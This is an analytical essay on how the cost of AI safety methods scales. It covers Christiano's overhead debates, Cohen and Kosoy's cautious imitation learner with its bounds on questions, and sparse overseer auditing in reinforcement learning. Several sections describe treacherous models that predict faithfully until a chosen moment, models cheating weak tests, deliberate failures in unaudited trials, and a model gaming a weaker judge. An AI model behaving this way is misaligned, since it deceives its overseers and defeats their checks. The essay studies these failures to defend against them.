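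Experts can also disagree about whether an algorithm is galactic. Volker Strassen's method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in time proportional to about n^2.81, compared with n^3 for the ordinary method. Lipton listed it as galactic. Michael Mitzenmacher replied that his students programmed it every year as homework, and that it became faster than the ordinary method for matrices with only tens of rows. Other readers answered that the students were comparing it with a slow version of the ordinary method, which runs ten or more times faster when a programmer adapts it to modern chips. One of them calculated that Strassen's method would need matrices with about 155,000 rows to make up for a tenfold difference in speed, so the crossover depends heavily on how well the ordinary method is engineered.

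Theorists still value galactic algorithms. Lipton noted that they can introduce techniques that later lead to practical algorithms, and can disprove a belief that a problem is inherently hard. Boaz Barak (2015), in *Erdős's book and the asymptotic religion*, similarly argued that even an impractical algorithm can show that brute force isn't the best anyone can do, and that faster algorithms often follow. He values asymptotic measures chiefly because they "keep us honest" and set targets that researchers can't reach without new ideas.

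A safety method with a constant overhead of 2^100 would be valuable in the same way. Nobody could run it, but it would show that the overhead doesn't have to grow, and researchers could then try to shrink the constant. This is a good reason to use the growth of the overhead as a research target, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer that method to one whose overhead ratio is 2 and slowly rising.

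### The argument from predictability

Christiano's second argument is that researchers can easily tell in advance when a method is plausibly competitive, but find it very hard to predict how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will be. If a safety method forbids some training technique, for example, they know straight away that the method won't be competitive in general, because the technique might turn out to be important. But they can't tell whether giving it up will add an overhead of 5 per cent or a factor of a thousand. Christiano worried that researchers who allowed themselves some unspecified overhead would decide that it would probably be fine, and turn out to be too optimistic. Like Barak, he thought a stricter standard made it easier to stay honest.

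The shortest-path results show how unreliable such forecasts can be even when the theory is exact. Castro and colleagues knew how both running times grow, and the main unknown was how much larger the new algorithm's constant was. If it is four times as large as Dijkstra's, the new algorithm becomes faster at about 10^20 points. If it is five times as large, the crossover is at about 10^38, so a 25 per cent increase in one constant moves it by 18 orders of magnitude. Alignment researchers usually have no formula for how a method's overhead grows, and a small error in guessing the exponent can have a large effect. If compute grows a millionfold, the overhead ratio rises about 4-fold if it grows as compute to the power 0.1, and about 16-fold if the power is 0.2.

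However, the argument applies to any unpredictable overhead, and some constant overheads are unpredictable too. A ban on a useful technique might impose a fixed overhead of 1.1 times or 100 times. But if a second model of the same size repeats all of the first model's work as a check, the ratio will predictably be close to 2 at every scale. This method also fails Christiano's standard of a shrinking share, but unpredictability can't be the reason.

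Shah said that the requirements for a method to be secure, competitive and scalable seemed very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for good outcomes. Christiano wanted to settle for less only once researchers knew why the requirements were impossible, and Shah replied that the reason may be very hard to find. He imagined researchers spending years trying to build a provably robust system, one that never fails catastrophically even on unusual inputs. They never succeed and never learn why, even though any system they trained would have been robust enough in practice.

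Shah's example is about security, but the same could happen with overhead. Researchers could spend years looking for a method whose overhead shrinks to nothing while a method with a constant 20 per cent overhead goes unused.

Theoretical computer science gives his worry some support. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that are quick to check, but that no algorithm can solve these problems in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. The best such result Lipton could report in 2011 separated solving from checking only for running times barely longer than proportional to the input size. If mathematicians with exact definitions have made so little progress in proving things impossible, alignment researchers without such definitions could wait a long time to learn that a safety standard cannot be met.

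Shah was not very confident in his view, because he could think of a few cases where conceptual work had been very important. Christiano answered the general worry by arguing that if the requirements can't be met, understanding clearly why would help people aim for something more modest and prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep looking, but it doesn't address Shah's case, in which they never reach that understanding. In that case, everyone else would be wrong to wait for them.

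### Safe until when?

A safety method may only have to last until something better replaces it, whereas the race argument is about what happens as systems grow without end. Carlsmith rejects the goal of "safety at all scales", the ability to go on safely building agents up to the most powerful ones possible. He sees no reason to assume that the same techniques must work at every scale. He thinks people should aim to get safe help from the first superintelligent systems, which would be vastly better than human experts at almost every kind of thinking, and use it to work out how to go further. He also puts much of his hope in somewhat weaker systems that could already make AI development a lot safer. If superintelligent systems tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way to scale further, he argues, people wouldn't have found one either.

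If Carlsmith is right, only the overhead between now and that handover matters. Suppose compute grows a hundredfold in that time, which takes just under three years at the current rate. An overhead ratio that starts at 2 would end at 3.2 if it grew as compute to the power 0.1, but at 20 if it grew as compute to the power 0.5, which could still be too much.

The handover also depends on people being able to evaluate the AI systems' new safety methods. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that this is especially hard for alignment research that can't rely on experiments, because having people think about the results is a fairly weak check. Experiments can only partly test a claim that a new method's overhead will stay low in systems nobody has built yet. Carlsmith expects automated experimental research to help, since AI systems could do a huge amount of work testing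 and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI research. He also accepts that a developer might get safe superintelligent help too late, because a dangerous AI has already escaped or less careful developers have most of the power.

Owen Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar view of the long run by a different argument in *Safety tax functions*. He defines the safety tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capability, and lets it change as the technology gets more powerful. Some problems have a lasting solution that is cheap to apply, as error-correcting codes are for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need new work as the technology changes. He expects the tax to start low, peak while people are still working out how to make powerful systems safe, and settle at a constant level once nothing important is left to discover about safety or capability. He guesses that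 the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and finally the level at which the tax settles. He thinks a peak of 0.1 per cent would be fairly easy to deal with, while having to spend 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination.

If he is right, no overhead grows forever, and a method is good enough if its overhead stays manageable until developers replace it, even if the ratio is still climbing at that point. The race argument still applies to any method whose ratio is likely to exceed what people can coordinate to accept before a replacement is ready. If a method's ratio starts at r₀ and has to stay below T while compute grows by a factor of H, the power can be at most log(T/r₀) / log(H). For example, if the ratio starts at 2, developers can accept 5, and the method has to last through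 10,000-fold growth, or a little under six years, the power has to stay below about 0.1. If the method only has to last through hundredfold growth, the power can be nearly 0.2.

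## How did one provably cautious learner run into an unaffordable cost?

Most arguments about overhead rely on guesses about how it will grow, but one safety method has a proven bound. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) described a learner that imitates a person and asks that person for help when unsure. They proved that it asks less and less often, but their bound on these requests contains a constant that depends on the probability the learner initially gave to the correct model of the person. In the debate that followed, Christiano argued that a constant of this kind could be 2^100 or more.

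### How the learner works

An imitation learner watches a demonstrator, usually a person, and tries to act as the demonstrator would. Earlier theory assumed that the environment resets, as if a driving system got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption, so their learner gets no resets, even during training, and may never recover from a mistake.

The learner starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a program that takes in the full history so far and outputs a probability for each action the demonstrator might take next. Each model also has a prior weight, the learner's initial probability that the model is correct. A common choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the program's length. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales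 the weights to sum to 1.

At each step the learner does three things:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a very small number.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It picks an action using these lowest probabilities. They usually sum to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

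Suppose the learner has kept two models. One assigns a probability of 0.9 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.1 to her turning right, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The learner turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If one model assigned a probability of 1 to left and the other assigned a probability of 1 to right, the learner would always ask.

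Cohen and colleagues tried this on a toy problem about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants four features (a Michelin star, for example) with particular probabilities, and quits if the recommendations clearly don't match. The learner considered 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Roughly 12,300 steps in each run required a recommendation, so the agent had to handle only about 4 per cent of them.

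### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the correct model is on the list, with prior weight w. The probability that the learner ever drops the correct model from the set it keeps is at most α/w, so α has to be well below w. In the toy problem, w was about 1.9 × 10^-6 and α was 10^-14, so this probability was at most about 5 in a billion.

A second theorem limits how often the learner asks. If A is the number of possible actions, and we add up the cubes of the probabilities of asking at every step, the expected total over an infinite life is at most

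A · α^-3 · (24/w + 12)

Because this total is finite, the learner must ask less and less often. But α has to be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w^4 as w shrinks. Halving w makes the bound at least 16 times larger. For the toy problem the bound is about 2 × 10^50, although the learner asked only 487 times. Cohen and colleagues called this dependence on w disappointing and didn't know whether a better proof could improve it.

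The same large number weakens the theorem about rare events, which limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. With the toy problem's numbers, the limit is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is zero or less than roughly 10^(−3 × 10^19).

A larger α would lower the bound on questions but could remove the protection. In a forum discussion of the paper, Koen Holtman imagined 10^10 models with equal weight, all of which agree with the demonstrator so far. With α at 10^-4, the learner keeps only 10^4 of them, and the correct one is almost certainly not among them. If all the incorrect models recommend killing the demonstrator at the same moment, the learner does so without asking. With α at 10^-11, it keeps all 10^10 models, including the correct one, and asks first, but the bound on its questions is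 10^21 times larger.

### Treacherous models

The models in Holtman's example are treacherous, meaning they predict the demonstrator well until a chosen moment, then give a false prediction that serves some other goal. Christiano had suggested in 2016 how such a model might get onto the list. A short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might guess that someone is using their universe to make predictions, and supply accurate ones until a false prediction would give them influence over the outside world.

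In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, AI Alignment Forum, 2021), Cohen presented the learner as a theoretical defence against treacherous models. While the learner keeps the correct model, a treacherous model can't make it do anything the demonstrator would never do. The correct model gives any such action a probability of zero, so the lowest probability among the models is also zero and the learner asks the demonstrator. The demonstrator's answer then counts against the treacherous model. Each treacherous model can require a separate question, so the number of questions depends on how many such models there are and whether they fail at different times.

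In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave a case in which the learner has to ask roughly N questions. Suppose it has N equally weighted models of a person who behaves predictably. One model is correct and the others are treacherous. The learner faces N decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. At one of them, which it can't identify in advance, all the treacherous models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. At every other decision, a single treacherous model disagrees with the rest, which all predict the right action.

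With 1,000 models, the first decision splits them 999 to 1. The majority is probably right, but following the majority is catastrophic if this is the dangerous decision. If the learner asks, the answer usually eliminates only one model, and the next decision presents the same problem. The learner has to keep asking until the dangerous decision arrives, which may be at the end. With N models, the correct one has a prior weight of 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1 divided by that weight. Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better in this case, and said the bound he had proved was worse.

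The learner needs far fewer questions when the models disagree more evenly. If each answer eliminates half the remaining weight, and the correct model has a prior weight of 2^-100, the learner needs about 100 questions instead of 2^100. Cohen expected learning to start in this logarithmic phase because most wrong models are wrong in obvious ways. He argued that if the learner's first observation were a paragraph of his forum comment, at least half the models that outweighed the correct one would have predicted something else. The paper suggests deliberately using this phase by having the demonstrator act alone for a while at the start. Any treacherous models that predict the demonstrator well will remain after this phase.

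### Kosoy's bound

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, replied to Christiano with a simpler algorithm whose bound separates the two phases. She assumed that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that every model predicts one of them with certainty. Her bound uses two quantities that the designers must know in advance:

- δ is a lower bound on the correct model's prior weight. The learner discards any model with less weight than this at the start.
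- ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign models, including treacherous ones.

In each round, let p0 be the total prior weight of the models that have made no mistakes so far and now predict 0, and let p1 be the same for 1. The learner applies this voting rule:

- If p0 is greater than p1 + ε, or p1 is zero, it outputs 0.
- If p1 is greater than p0 + ε, or p0 is zero, it outputs 1.
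- Otherwise it asks the person.

The malign models have a total weight of at most ε, so removing them cannot reverse a lead of more than ε. The learner therefore acts only when the other models would have chosen the same action without the malign ones, or when all the remaining models agree. Kosoy assumed that a vote without malign models is safe, and that asking is always at least as safe as acting. She thought both assumptions needed more scrutiny.

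To count the questions, let P be the total weight of the models still in play. When the learner asks, the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier side weighs at most (P + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side, so P falls to at most (P + ε)/2. While P is much larger than ε, this roughly halves it, and after about log2(1/ε) questions it is no more than 2ε. Every remaining model weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left. Each further question eliminates at least one, because the learner asks only when both sides have some support. The total number of questions is therefore

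O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ)

When ε is 10^-6 and δ is 10^-9, this comes to about 20 questions in the first phase and at most 2,000 in the second. In Christiano's hard case, ε is nearly 1 and δ is 1/N, so the bound is again about N.

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for a Bayesian learner imitating a predictable person. For people who behave partly at random, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)^2, because treachery could then consist of small shifts in probability. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more.

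### How 100 bits become a factor of 10^30

This estimate comes from how the prior weights programs by length. If every extra bit halves a model's weight, a treacherous model that is 100 bits shorter than the intended one starts with 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) times the intended model's weight. For models a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano thought it would be surprising if the shortest honest and treacherous models were closer in length than that.

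Cohen objected that a single treacherous model takes only one question to stop, however much it outweighs the correct model. Christiano replied that if one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the intended program, about 2^100 treacherous programs must be no longer than the intended one, since the short one can be padded with extra bits. Cohen accepted this. If the padded copies all fail at the same moment, one question still eliminates them all, so the worst case also requires the extra bits to make the copies fail at different times.

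The table shows how the bound grows with the difference in length. The human time is how long one person would take, answering one question a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Extra bits in the intended model | ε/δ | Human time for ε/δ answers | (ε/δ)^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 10^6 |
| 20 | 1 million | 9 years | 10^12 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 9,000 years | 10^18 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 9 million years | 10^24 |
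| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^25 years | 10^60 |

A team of a thousand people could answer the questions for a 30-bit difference in nine years, but not those for a 40-bit difference. At 100 bits, the bound on questions is larger than the number of steps the learner will ever take, so the learner could ask the person at every step and still stay within the bound.

### The cost of running every hypothesis

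Christiano's second worry was about run-time overhead. Kosoy's rule needs a prediction from every model still under consideration, whereas ordinary training produces one network and runs only that network. He thought that searching for a neural network resembles looking for the most probable model, and that efficient algorithms in general would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. If so, Kosoy's algorithm would multiply the computation needed to run the system by ε/δ.

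For a trillion-parameter model, a factor of 2^100 would raise the computation needed for a thousand-token answer to about 2.5 × 10^45 FLOP. Running that on current chips would take the Sun's entire energy output for about eleven weeks.

Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm would need to run only several plausible hypotheses, not all of them. She noted that a treacherous model is itself an efficient program, yet it somehow accounts for both its own universe and the one it is trying to influence. Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. He argued that a treacherous model has to consider only a short list of possibilities, while the learner must search widely enough not to miss the correct one. Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starting points, or training a second network to give the opposite prediction and checking how much harder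 that was. She had many such ideas but said she was nowhere near a solution.

Hubinger was sceptical about using several networks because he expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly, and probably more so as they got larger. Ten networks that all make the same mistake take ten times as much compute to run as one, and offer little protection. Cohen agreed that such networks might share errors, and claimed only a theoretical solution, for an ideal Bayesian learner.

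Making the learner more useful would also require more questions. To get beyond human performance, researchers would want to combine many imitation steps, as iterated amplification does. Christiano noted that with N imitated people working together, the extra risk from each might have to be as low as 1/N, and he expected the number of questions to grow at least in inverse proportion to that risk. Cohen doubted that anyone could do better. He thought his bounds would still hold across successive rounds of imitation but would grow.

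### Is the ratio really that large?

Cohen thought treacherous models were probably longer than honest ones. To be convincing, a treacherous model has to predict what the person would do, and it also has to determine when to stop cooperating. Removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest model. Christiano answered that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. The treacherous model might use reasoning to reconstruct the details of the person from very little information, while the honest model would have to include those details explicitly.

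He added that if Cohen was right, nobody would need the cautious learner, because the shortest model that fits the data would be good enough. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. The learner is therefore most useful if treacherous models have an advantage of between zero and perhaps 30 bits. Below that range a simpler method would work, and above it the bound no longer guarantees a practical overhead.

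Cohen also argued that many treacherous models would fail at the same time, because some moments offer much better opportunities than others. One answer could then eliminate a large fraction of them, and the logarithmic phase would continue. Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would avoid any moment when the learner was likely to ask. He argued that if there are a billion such models and the person will answer only a billion questions, the models can do at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

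Cohen replied that the learner sees the models' predictions before deciding whether to ask the person. As long as the learner keeps the correct model, any false prediction triggers a question, so a treacherous model that acts early gains nothing. It only uses up the person's patience, which benefits other treacherous models, which probably have different goals. Hubinger thought the models might still manage to coordinate. Cohen accepted that his argument might be very hard to formalize without assuming the conclusion.

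Kosoy tried to reduce ε/δ by changing the prior. She had first argued that the ratio could be large only if we were almost certainly living in a simulation already, but withdrew this after Christiano's objections. A model of the world needs laws of physics and "bridge rules" that specify where in that world the data come from. Simulated beings who deliberately target important places can make those rules much shorter, which gives the treacherous model its advantage. Kosoy proposed drawing the physics from a prior that favours short programs, and the bridge rules from a separate prior that favours easy computations but allows long descriptions. The honest model could then have long bridge rules with little penalty, so the treacherous model would lose its advantage.

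She observed that her prior differs from the ordinary one by only a factor of O(1), but that the source of the problem is "also 'merely' a factor of O(1)". Theorists usually ignore such factors because switching to another programming language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits. But if that number is 100, the switch can change a model's weight by a factor of 2^100, which could make ε/δ harmless or disastrous.

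Christiano found the approach frightening because treacherous models could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect honest and treacherous models about equally, leaving the ratio between them much the same, but neither Kosoy nor Christiano had a way to calculate that ratio.

### Later work

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter returned to the question of which models are simpler. They considered a model in which intelligent beings pick an important world they could exploit and broadcast data from it. They argued that a model that picks the world the same way but leaves out the beings should be shorter, and that finding the right place in the right world is just as hard for the beings as for an honest model. They added that if an explanation with such beings were simpler, we ought to believe it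 about our own lives.

Cohen and Hutter also make a separate argument about neural networks. Suppose one part of a network imitates people and a second, scheming part controls whether the imitation is output. During training, the imitation must always be output, so a constant would work as well as the scheming part. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to gradually remove that part. They don't consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If they are right, ε/δ may well be small, but they don't estimate the difference in bits. Christiano's point about programs that generate longer programs also applies to their first argument.

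The cautious learner is still theoretical. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proposed using it to restrain reinforcement-learning agents. Developers often penalise these agents for departing from a model that imitates people. But an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even if no person would act that way, and the agent can exploit this. The cautious learner would avoid the problem in theory, but an exact version takes too much computation to run, and the researchers could not test the proposal experimentally.

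*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does not use Bayesian weights. The agent measures how similar its situation is to earlier ones and asks a mentor for help when the situation is unfamiliar. The paper proves that both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor fall towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

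This removes the prior from the bound but introduces a different exponential dependence, on the number of dimensions n needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). To cut the guaranteed average shortfall tenfold, the agent has to run 10^(2n+2) times as long, which is 10,000 times as long in one dimension and 10^22 times as long in ten.

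### What the bound leaves open

Kosoy's algorithm queries a human a limited number of times however long it runs, so its overhead in human time is additive. If we measure scale by running time, it meets even Christiano's standard that overhead should shrink as a share of the total. But that standard was about increasingly powerful systems, and we can't tell from the bound what happens to ε/δ as models get larger.

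Christiano wondered whether the difference in length might be 0.01 per cent or 0.00000001 per cent. For a trillion-bit model, the first is 100 million bits and the second is 100. If the difference is a fixed percentage of the model's length, doubling the length squares ε/δ, so the supposedly constant overhead grows exponentially. If the difference stays at 10 bits at every model size, a person could answer all the questions in a few days. The theorem is consistent with both possibilities, so using it to judge whether the method is competitive requires an estimate of ε/δ and of how it changes with model size.

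## Can an expensive overseer train a system that is cheap to run?

A safe system that is too expensive to compete might still be able to train a cheaper one. In the essay where he set additive overhead as his goal, Christiano argued that if researchers could build an aligned system only 10 per cent as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it as an overseer. It would judge the actions of an ordinary, efficient system during training, and that system would learn to act in ways the overseer approves of.

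The overseer only produces training data, so running the trained system takes no extra compute. In the earlier example, a system took 10^26 FLOP to train and 3 × 10^26 over a lifetime of use. A safe system that needs ten times as much compute for both training and use has an overhead ratio of 10. Suppose developers instead use that safe system to judge one training trial in a hundred, and each judgement takes as much compute as ten trials. Training then takes 10 per cent more compute, running the trained system still takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the overall ratio is 1.025.

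Using an expensive overseer only to train a system avoids the cost of running the overseer all the time, but developers still have to build it. If the overseer had to be a sparse model like Gao and colleagues', and as capable as the system it judges, developers would need 100 to 1,000 times the ordinary training compute before they began training that system. Iterated amplification doesn't require training a separate overseer, because its overseer is a person helped by several copies of the model being trained.

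### Judging a few trials and correcting the rest

Christiano also described how to use the overseer sparingly in reinforcement learning. Let R be a reward that is easy to compute for one trial, such as whether a program passes some tests, and let A be the score the overseer would give the same trial. Every trial earns R. In a random fraction p of trials, the developers also consult the overseer and add (A − R)/p to the reward.

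Suppose a program cheats its way through the tests, so R is 1, but the overseer would score it 0. If p is 0.01, then on average 99 out of 100 such trials earn 1, and the remaining one earns 1 − 100 = −99. The average is 0, which is the overseer's score. For any trial, the expected reward is

R + p · (A − R)/p = A

The signal is therefore unbiased, meaning that it equals A on average however bad R is. A bad R does make it noisier. The correction is (A − R)/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average square, or second moment, is

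p · E[(A − R)²]/p² = E[(A − R)²]/p

The square root of this is roughly the standard deviation of the correction. If one judgement takes as many resources as c ordinary trials, the average trial takes 1 + p·c times the resources of an ordinary one. The table uses c = 100 and two values for the root-mean-square gap between the cheap reward and the overseer's score.

| p | Cost per trial | Deviation if the gap is 0.1 | Deviation if the gap is 0.01 |
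|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

At p = 0.001, training costs only 10 per cent more, but with a gap of 0.1 the noise is about three times the whole range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Christiano proposed training a model to predict A from all the available information, including R, and using its prediction in place of R. He suggested that p could then be about as small as the predictor's error. With an error of 0.01, setting p to 0.01 would double the cost of training and give noise with a deviation of about 0.1. With an error of 0.001, setting p to 0.001 would add only 10 per cent to the cost and reduce the deviation to 0.03. These costs leave out training and running the predictor, and any extra trials needed to average out the noise.

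Averaged over many trials, the noise is the gap divided by the square root of the number of judgements. With a gap of 0.1, 100 judgements bring the noise down to 0.01, whether developers spread them over 1,000 trials or 100,000. If n judgements are enough for a training run of N trials, the ratio is 1 + n·c/N. If n stays fixed while N grows a hundredfold and c, the cost of a judgement relative to a trial, grows tenfold, the extra share n·c/N falls to a tenth of what it was. An overseer with a growing overhead could therefore produce a system with a sublinear one, as long as n·c grows more slowly than N.

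Statisticians call the same estimator prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to human ratings and notes that it stays unbiased even when the predictor is biased. Weighting the predictor well also keeps the variance from exceeding that of the human ratings alone. But *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the version that tunes this weight automatically can do worse than human labels alone. It helps only if the predictor's correlation with the true labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels.

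A good predictor can greatly reduce the use of an expensive overseer. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that combines scarce trials with plentiful simulated ones. With the best weighting, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the results of the two kinds of trial. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 per cent of the variance, and 0.99 leaves 2 per cent.

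### How sparse can the judgements be?

Developers can't do without the overseer entirely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with an automatic check that accepts some wrong answers. It proves that no algorithm can detect these errors from the training record alone, however complete, because the record would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct.

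They then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a check that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the model passed the check 99.4 per cent of the time but was right only 2.2 per cent of the time. When they audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the direction of training, it was right 97.2 per cent of the time. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2 per cent. At c = 100, auditing a quarter instead of all of them would cut the training ratio from about 101 to about 26 and lower accuracy by two percentage points.

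*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Christiano's form of correction more directly, on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. At the start, about a quarter of the models' answers passed a weak test by cheating. In one environment, Countdown-Code, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it often cheated by changing the target. Li and colleagues audited a random 28 per cent of the passing answers and divided the correction by 0.28. An undetected cheat earned a reward of 1.2, and a detected one earned −5.94.

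Cheating fell below 1 per cent of answers, but because of the noise, these models scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with about the same number of targeted audits. The training method compares several answers to the same problem, so an undetected cheat is rewarded most when few of the other answers pass. The targeted audits therefore started with the problems where the fewest answers passed, and gave every detected cheat a fixed penalty. They used 28 per cent as many labels as auditing every passing answer, and the results were within about two points of each other.

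The correction can also fail when the training algorithm divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers, as many versions do. One very large correction increases the spread, which shrinks the correction itself. When Li and colleagues kept this step, cheating stayed at about 19 per cent in the one run they tried.

Auditing too few answers also failed. On programming problems, targeted audits of 10 per cent of the passing answers left cheating at 40 to 45 per cent, while auditing 20 per cent nearly eliminated it. Auditing 10 per cent also worked when the corrections were three times as large, so the threshold depends on the design. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) found a similar threshold in a synthetic setting, where learning failed when less than about 1 per cent of interactions were audited and stopped improving once audits reached around 5 per cent.

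If a judgement takes as many resources as 100 trials, auditing 20 per cent of trials gives a ratio of 21, and auditing 5 per cent gives 6. For Christiano's overseer, at ten trials a judgement, the ratios are 3 and 1.5. Li and colleagues' budgets counted only answers that had passed the weak test, so the true ratios would be somewhat lower. Auditing at these rates takes far fewer resources than judging every trial, but none of these experiments came close to showing that auditing one trial in a thousand is enough. The strong check in Li and colleagues' experiments was also reliable and needed few resources, unlike the overseers that developers would most want to use sparingly.

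### Learning to predict the overseer

Any ratio below about 2 depends on the predictor. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano proposed training the predictor alongside the main system, and suggested that it might compare answers instead of scoring them, because comparisons remain useful as the answers improve. He also wanted the overseer to judge the most informative cases first. He thought getting a learned evaluator to work well would be challenging.

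Recent work shows that predictors can be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small judge on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, for about $2.43. The small judge used 2.3 hours of judging time during a training run, compared with 25 hours for a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts, and it produced the better model. However, GPT-4o also scored the final models, which may have favoured the judge trained on its labels. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaced a language-model judge with programs, which labelled 20,000 pairs of answers for about a fiftieth of the cost. Reward models trained on the programs' labels did slightly better on an outside benchmark than those trained on GPT-4's labels.

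Predictors tend to be worst on difficult cases, and an average can hide this. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers. On the full test set, switching to a judge 42 times cheaper lost only about three percentage points of accuracy. On the hardest cases, Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $100 to run on the full set, was right 69.7 per cent of the time, while the best judge costing under $3 was right 57.0 per cent of the time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge with 27 billion parameters successfully trained a model with 1.7 billion, in a single run on mathematics. But on problems that the small model mostly failed, the reward was too high. It gave answers an average 28 per cent chance of being right, and only 17 per cent were right.

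### Rare failures set a minimum

A predictor can have a small average error and still miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose its root-mean-square error is 0.01, the system fails catastrophically once in a million trials, and the predictor scores each failure 1 when the overseer would score it 0. These failures raise the predictor's mean squared error by only 1 per cent. A run of 10 million trials contains about ten of them, and at p = 0.01 there is a 90 per cent chance that the overseer sees none. For the overseer to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, p must be about 0.26, which raises the cost from 2 to 27.

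The estimator is still unbiased in this case, but only on average over many repetitions. At p = 0.01, the system loses 100 points for each detected failure, and with enough repetitions these penalties would discourage the behaviour, but they don't stop a system from deliberately failing once in a trial nobody judges. Christiano recognised this. He thought a strong system could learn what people want from very little data, and that the need to handle adversarial errors limits how rarely developers can consult the overseer.

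This conflicts with hopes for a small, fixed amount of human feedback. In the discussion of *How much alignment data will we need in the long run*, one commenter thought a good goal was under a few hundred hours, because developers would readily pay for that much. At one judgement a minute, 300 hours gives 18,000 judgements. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the rule behind the earlier testing figures, which is that ruling out failure rates above ε takes about 3/ε clean audits. So 18,000 clean judgements can rule out only failure rates above about one in 6,000.

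Developers can do better by choosing which trials to judge. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes that a cheap auditor screen every answer. An expensive judge then reviews all the answers the auditor flags, plus a random sample of the rest that is hidden from both the system and the auditor. Suppose the auditor flags 1 per cent of answers, including 80 per cent of the catastrophic ones, and the random sample is 0.1 per cent of the rest. At c = 100, the ratio is about 2.1, nearly the same as for p = 0.01, but the judge reviews 80 per cent of the catastrophic answers instead of 1 per cent. However, if the system learns to fail in ways the auditor doesn't flag, the judge reviews only one such failure in a thousand.

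### What the overseer has to know

Even with perfect sampling, the system learns to satisfy the overseer, which is useful only if the overseer's scores reflect what people want. Christiano's condition is that, whatever evidence the system has, the overseer's expected score for each action must equal the action's expected value to people. If the system knows that a plan has a flaw and that the overseer won't find it, the condition fails and training rewards the flawed plan.

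He thought the condition was realistic because the overseer can put far more work into a judgement than the system puts into its action, but that extra work raises c. If scrutiny must take longer as systems become more capable, c keeps growing and p must shrink to limit the overhead. A smaller p makes the signal noisier unless the predictor improves.

Training can also teach a system to exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement, even if the system has no wish to deceive. If a strange answer happens to get a high reward because the overseer misjudges it, training makes similar answers more common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this at Google DeepMind when they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

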